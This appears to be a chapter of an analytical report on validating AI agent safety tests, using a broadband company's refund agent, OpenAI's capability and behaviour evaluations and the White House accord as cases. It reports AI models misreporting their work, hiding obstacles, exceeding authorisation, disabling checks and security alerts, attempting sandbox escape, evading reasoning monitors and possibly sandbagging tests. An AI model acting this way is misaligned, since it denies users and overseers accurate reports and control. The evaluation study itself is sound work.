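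Repeating every test after every change would cost too much. Before the company approves the agent, it should write down which changes would invalidate which results, so that it knows which tests to repeat.

| Change | Results that lapse | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All of them | Repeat the whole list |
| New tool or wider permission | Entries on conduct and missing abilities that involve it | Review the hazards, add entries, then test |
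| New instructions | Behaviour items, and any ability the instructions affect | Repeat those tests with the new instructions |
| Longer memory or more reasoning time | Claims that an ability is missing, and limits that apply across several messages | Repeat with the new settings |
| New kind of customer | Evidence about performance in use | Test with those customers' wording and problems |

Developers save effort by applying some conclusions about earlier models to new ones. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, for models that don't exceed the capabilities of its existing ones. This is reasonable if the comparison with the earlier model is sound, but the two can be hard to rank. On Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better.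 Anthropic used further evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still more capable in that field. Any error in the earlier model's assessment also carries over to the new one.

After a change, the company should run the old and new agents on the same fixed set of questions, in the same week and with the same test harness. It should compare individual answers as well as totals. If both versions get 194 of 200 conversations right but fail on different ones, the score stays the same despite six new failures, which the company should read first.

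A fixed test set gradually becomes less informative even if nobody leaks it. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily identify a test as artificial even if earlier models treated it as realistic. The company should measure test awareness again each time and replace conversations that the agent has begun to recognise as tests.

Every approval also needs an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. A supplier may, for example, alter a model without changing its name. The company can set the date by deciding how much harm it would accept before the next test. If the refund error rate doubled from 3 to 6 per cent the day after approval, 10,000 conversations a month would produce 300 extra errors a month. With a six-month expiry date and no other checks, that could mean 1,800 extra errors. If the company would accept only 600, it should test again after two months or check live refunds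 more often.

Incidents should bring the date forward and add entries to the list. Infobae recounts an OpenAI case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover security notifications and switched them off. A good entry would state that a user's request about messages never changes the organisation's own alerts, and would include test conversations about email, texts and other channels, because a test that repeats the user's words would cover only this case. The incident would also be a reason to void earlier results on following instructions, since those tests evidently missed an important way an agent can misread instructions.

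### An update that passes the old list

Suppose the company's supplier releases a new model version, and the company decides at the same time to let its agent issue account credits of up to £200. Until then, only human staff could do this. A credit reduces the customer's next bill, whereas a refund returns money to a bank account.

The company first repeats its old checklist. The new agent handles 195 of 200 refund conversations correctly, one more than before, and keeps to its £50 refund limit in all 300 conversations where a customer presses for more, so it passes under the old rules. But the test harness never connected the agent to the credit system, so the agent couldn't have issued a credit in those 300 conversations.

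The company then connects a practice copy of the credit system and runs the 300 conversations again. The agent passes again, because the marking program counts only refunds. An adviser reads the transcripts and finds 18 in which the agent paid a £50 refund and added a credit without asking a human. One customer who demanded £120 received £50 in her account and £70 off her next bill. The agent followed the written entry every time, but the company had wanted a person to approve any large payout. It had written "refund" because refunds were then the only way the agent could give money away.

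If 5 per cent of the company's 10,000 monthly refund customers plead, and their conversations resemble the 300, the company can expect about 30 such payouts a month (0.05 × 0.06 × 10,000). Its payment software won't block them, because it controls only refunds.

Under the rules for changes, a new model version voids every result, but repeating the old checklist would not have exposed the problem. The wider permission also requires a hazard review, in which the company would notice that credits are another form of payment. The company then replaces the entry with one that requires human approval when a customer's refunds, credits and discounts total more than £50 in 30 days. It also adds tests in which the customer returns a week later.

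The break-in entry also needs attention, because the company had evidence only about the payment software, and the credit system may have different flaws. Until testers have examined the credit system, the company can leave credits to human staff and release the new version with its old permissions, provided it passes the rest of the revised list.

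## Which lists now in use have been validated

The broadband company rents its model, so it relies on somebody else's list before it runs any tests of its own. The supplier has already decided the model is safe enough to release, and the company can judge how far to trust that decision by asking six questions. Did anyone analyse the domain, meaning the work or hazards the list represents? Did anyone check that the tests measure the right property? Is there a reason for the pass mark? Has anyone studied whether the results predict what happens in use? Who did the checking? When does the result expire?

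The table covers OpenAI's tests of its most capable models and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. "None found" means no known public evidence. Evidence may still exist, particularly in a developer's confidential files.

| Question | OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities | OpenAI's behaviour tests | White House accord |
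|---|---|---|---|
| Domain analysed? | Partly, through threat models | Partly, from known failures and searches for new ones | None found, though it names areas of concern |
| Tests checked? | Partly: a fresh test replaced one that may have leaked, and outsiders ran their own | Partly: a study compared one test with real use | It specifies no tests |
| Pass mark justified? | Levels described in words; reasons for particular scores: none found | None found | It sets no pass mark |
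| Prediction studied? | None found | Yes, for some kinds of conduct, with mixed results | None found |
| Who checked? | OpenAI and several outside evaluators | OpenAI and some outside evaluators | Each company's own team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| When does it expire? | No fixed date found; OpenAI tests again for new models | No fixed date found; OpenAI tests again for new models | None found |

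OpenAI's behaviour tests have the best answer to the fourth question, which is usually the hardest. No column has a good answer to the third question.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and models at higher levels need stronger safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has publicly released at the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems. Reaching one of these levels therefore doesn't prevent a release. Placing a model too low is the dangerous mistake, because the model is then released with weaker safeguards than it needs.

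The levels are based on some analysis of hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on threat models, and thezvi quotes the part on self-improvement. In one scenario, a model corrupts research that later safety decisions depend on, for example by altering test code or misleading researchers about an experiment. In another, research agents get hold of credentials or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

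The tests for self-improvement are narrower. OpenAI asks the model to find out why a research experiment failed, write a faster program for one of its chips, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an existing model through further training, and build a model from competition data. These tasks are a fair sample of research engineering, but they don't test whether a model can decide what to investigate or whether it would tamper with the results. Thezvi considers them good enough when combined with what staff learn from using the model. That may be right, but outsiders can't examine what staff have learned the way they could examine a test.

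OpenAI has checked some of its tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test the model also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

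Infobae reports that on a test of V8 and Chrome vulnerabilities from the same months, GPT-6 Astra later ran arbitrary code in 31.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5 per cent. If that test used the same 20 vulnerabilities, and attempts on any one of them tend to succeed or fail together, it amounts to about 20 independent trials. The newer model's true rate could then be anywhere from about 32 to 75 per cent. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure because both were tested on the same vulnerabilities.

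This uncertainty hardly matters for the Critical level. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model at this level as one that, with suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. A model that finds two unknown vulnerabilities and uses them in an attack during testing has already done much of this, so testers can interpret the result without a carefully justified pass mark.

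Decisions that a model has not reached a level are much harder to defend. In the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. If each challenge counts as one independent trial, 15 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 18 per cent.

Biology shows the same difficulty, because OpenAI did not place GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level there. According to thezvi, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and made a little progress on those for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both gains and losses, while two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. These evaluators may have measured different skills, so they could all be right. Thezvi suspects from the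 pattern of scores that the model recognised the tests and held back. He has no direct evidence of intent, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

Evaluators also disagreed about cybersecurity. OpenAI's own test showed a large improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the security firm Irregular found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models. The disagreement didn't affect how the two models were classified, because both were at the Critical level. If they had been just below it, the choice of test could have decided which safeguards they got.

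Little is known about how well any of these scores predict harm. The laboratory trial with novices compared AI help with a real outcome, but outside researchers ran it, and the models dated from mid-2025. There is no known comparable study of the GPT-6 models.

### Behaviour tests

OpenAI usually writes a behaviour test after it has seen a model fail in a particular way, so its list of tests covers past failures well. The tests for GPT-6.2 cover getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the company's published rules for its models.

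OpenAI looks for new kinds of failure by giving auditor agents a large computing budget and letting them alter tasks until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sealed test environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and turns them into fixed tests. This is a sensible way to extend a list, similar to the searches for unlisted hazards described earlier. But OpenAI has published no estimate of how many kinds of failure the auditors still miss. Two audit teams working separately could provide a rough estimate from the overlap between their findings.

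The strongest check on any of these tests is the comparison of six coding agents described in the previous section. It left open whether the agents failed a test because they misread its purpose, so Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, also tested this with an experiment. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

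The test therefore measures both whether an agent respects warnings and whether it works out that the test is about warnings. The second rarely arises in ordinary work, where, Infobae reports, the agents' written reasoning mentioned being tested in only 5 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A tester could reduce the problem by removing clues to the test's purpose, such as details that look like planted instructions.

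The scores are more useful for comparing models than for setting a pass mark, because the gap between test and use varied widely. Even the comparison is based on only six models, and two unrelated rankings of six will correlate at 0.77 or more about one time in twenty.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists many other behaviour tests. Some check whether the model lies about code it has written, admits that a search tool is broken, or looks for messages from other agents. No similar comparison between those tests and real use is known. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap directly, so more comparisons may follow.

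OpenAI also forecasts misconduct by replaying real work. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A flag is a judgement by a monitor, so the result depends on the monitor detecting misconduct equally well in both models. It may not, because OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

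Suppose the two models misbehave equally often, but the monitor catches 80 per cent of the older model's misconduct and only 40 per cent of the newer one's. The newer model will then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. As far as the published summary shows, OpenAI did not instruct the model to hide anything in the coding simulation, so the real difference in detection may be small. People could find out how large it is by reading a random sample of unflagged work from both models.

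OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But in an outside test run in simulation, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Both results can be true, because a model can break restrictions less often overall but break one of them more often. A customer concerned about supply-chain attacks would still draw the wrong conclusion from OpenAI's overall comparison.

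Outside checks depend on the model as well as the evaluator. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, and an approval file that recorded only "externally evaluated" would not show a case like this.

OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It publishes new results with new models but does not appear to set a date after which an existing approval automatically lapses, so the broadband company would have to set its own expiry date.

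### What the White House accord adds

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. Each company is to have an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether these controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports.

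Three of the four layers concern who does the checking. That is useful, since a developer that writes, runs and marks its own tests has reasons to be lenient. But the auditor's task is to check whether the controls are operating "as intended". If a company intends to run 300 behaviour tests before each launch and does so every time, an auditor can truthfully confirm this, even if the tests measure little more than whether the model can recognise a test. To validate the list, the auditor would also have to examine whether these are the right tests to run.

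Each company can also mean something different. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could eventually fill gaps such as the lack of a shared definition of what counts as exceeding a model's permissions.

The accord does not settle whether its commitments should become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order in which the president called for a voluntary arrangement allowing the government to examine leading models before release. The law firm sees the accord as a move away from that approach, towards companies policing themselves. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within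 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

### Certificates for organisations, rules for auditors

Suppliers may also advertise approvals that don't concern the model at all. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, not for how a model behaves. The broadband company could reasonably take a certificate as a sign that the supplier assigns responsibility for risks and keeps records, but the certificate wouldn't show how often the agent pays out more than £50.

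Legislation in some American states covers auditors, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. These measures concern the fifth question, who checks. The history of teacher licensing shows why deciding who checks isn't enough. New York hired an outside company to build its tests, and the company surveyed hundreds of teachers without establishing what teachers do.

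The European Union's code of practice is easier to examine as a list, because it names the capabilities and tendencies that developers should assess. The study that compared it with six public benchmarks found that the benchmarks had no questions on several of the most serious entries. Because the study used the code's list as its standard, it tested the benchmarks and not whether the list was complete or had the right entries. Checking that would require comparing the list with an independent source, such as records of AI incidents.

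The statistical methods NIST has published as guidance on running tests can be used to check whether a score is precise and how much it would vary on new questions. They don't cover which hazards an authority should test or what failure rate it should accept.

Private certificates for AI agents, such as AIUC-1, are closer to what the broadband company wants, since it is buying an agent. Before relying on one, the company should ask the certifier for its evidence under each of the six headings, and which version of the agent it tested, with which tools and permissions. A certificate based on tests of an agent that could only answer questions is little help in judging one that pays refunds. A certifier that has refused or revoked certificates should be able to say what later happened with those agents, which would be rare and valuable evidence about prediction.

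### The launch that behaviour tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives two reasons. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

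OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. An agent that gets past every obstacle will sometimes get past one that somebody put there on purpose. A test of persistence alone would have shown the new model's improvement but not this risk.

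Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reports its work. That bar is not public. Press accounts mention deployment thresholds but don't give any, and no published figures have been found for the failure rates, the number of trials or the pass marks. It is also unclear whether OpenAI fixed the pass marks before it saw the results. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a section headed "Blocker Deception", on whether a model hides the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task, and GPT-6.1 Astra may well have taken the same test.

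The missing numbers matter more in light of the successor's results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the company's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a problem closely related to the second reason. The release may still have been justified, since the new model could be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could have weighed this against other results. OpenAI may also have changed its standard for release. Scores for all three models on the same test would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

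OpenAI shelved a planned release on the eve of its developer conference, so the tests evidently had some influence on the company's decision. This is evidence about the last link in the validity argument, from forecast to decision, but it doesn't prove that the tests work. Even an accurate checklist is useless if nobody would act on it, and many checklists are never put to this test.

But a bad test can also stop a launch. A test that has nothing to do with conduct and fails one model in ten at random has a 65 per cent chance of stopping at least one of ten launches. Each time it does, the developer will appear to have caught a dangerous model, and nobody will find out otherwise because the model stays unreleased. Licensing boards likewise don't find out how the candidates they fail would have practised.

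The test therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved worse with users. Absolute scores call for caution because Hsu and Arnesen's six models did better in use than in the test, and GPT-6.1 Astra might also have stayed within an acceptable limit in ordinary work. The finding that it did worse than its predecessor is probably more reliable, because the models' ranking in the test tended to hold in use. On balance the decision looks defensible, but it rests on a comparison of unknown size.

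OpenAI is better placed than a licensing board to learn from a refusal. It could replay the same real conversations with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and check whether the shelved model oversteps most often. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI intends to train the shelved model further for later versions, so it should still be available for such a study.

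### Whether to use unvalidated lists for now

No list here has a complete validity argument, so authorities and companies have to decide whether to use the lists in the meantime. The main argument for using them is that they give early warning. OpenAI keeps fixed tests partly to catch known problems that return in a new model. A drop in score from one version to the next is worth investigating even if nobody knows what the score means once the model is deployed.

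A test can give early warning only while its scores can still change. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. Newer tests did only a little better, with 43 per cent of those less than two years old saturated, against 55 per cent of those more than five years old. Replacing a saturated test therefore helps for a time, perhaps a short one. An unchanged score can also mislead. Thezvi argues that because models are getting better at recognising tests, a new model that only matches the old one's results has probably got worse. That inference is too strong, since the effect of recognition varies from model to model, but the same score from two generations clearly isn't the same evidence.

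Supporters also point to transparency. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra left out more obstacles and was easier to jailbreak, and thezvi, who often criticises the company harshly, gave it credit for reporting this plainly. Customers could then watch for both problems. If OpenAI had kept its judgement informal, outsiders would have had nothing to question. Critics can reply that a developer chooses which tests to publish and which details to leave out, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to publish more about each test, beginning with the number of trials and the pass mark.

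Comparability is the weakest part of the case, at least between developers. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad safety protocol that all the leading developers apply consistently. Developers differ in the threats they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the way they score an answer. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 2 per cent of attempts to bypass their safety training. A developer that allows one attempt per request will report a failure rate of 2 per cent. One that allows 50 independent attempts, and records a failure if any of them produces a harmful answer, will report 64 per cent. The two models are equally safe, but a regulator who compared only the reported rates would conclude that one was far more dangerous.

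Ulurmak and Kurban want developers to set the number of attempts in advance and report it. They also advise keeping evidence of what a model can do separate from evidence of how well its safety behaviour holds up and how much its developer discloses, and keeping those last two separate from each other, because a combined score would let a developer's openness make up for an unsafe model.

Opponents of provisional use worry most about false assurance. When the White House accord came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that its controls and audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. The companies have promised to carry out audits, but they haven't agreed on what the auditors will test and there are no results yet, so it is too early to say whether that confidence is justified.

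Limiting what anyone may do on the basis of a pass on an unvalidated list is a better safeguard than the usual one, which is to label the list as provisional. Labels help people who read the full document, but they tend to be dropped when a salesperson, a minister or a headline writer passes on the result. This is how a bar examination score came to sound like a qualification to give legal advice. A limit, such as approval for only 100 customers, is harder to misunderstand.

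Critics also object that developers will focus on the listed items. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a regulator counts refusals, a developer can train its model to refuse more while neglecting hazards that no test covers. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a risk common to benchmarks and safety training, though they warn that a suspicious pattern of scores doesn't by itself show that it has happened. Private questions and regular renewal reduce the damage but do little about the neglect of unlisted hazards, because a developer with a fixed budget still has reason to spend it on what is tested. Setting aside part of the testing budget for searching for hazards without a list would address this more directly.

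Whether an unvalidated test is good enough depends on the decision. It can justify delaying a launch or investigating, because a false alarm usually wastes only time. It is a poor reason to give a system wider permissions, since a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But delay might also do harm, for example when a medical system would serve people who otherwise have no care. An authority then has to estimate the harm from both waiting and deploying.

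The broadband company loses little by delaying a new version. Suppose it has drafted a test of how the agent treats customers who mention illness or debt, but has no evidence that the results predict anything. If a new version does clearly worse than the last, the company keeps the old version and reads the transcripts. If the new version passes, the agent gets no extra powers, and staff continue to review every disconnection involving these customers. After six months, experienced advisers mark 300 live conversations with such customers without seeing the test results. If the conversations show the same faults as the test, the company can begin to rely on it. If they don't, it should rewrite the test or drop it.
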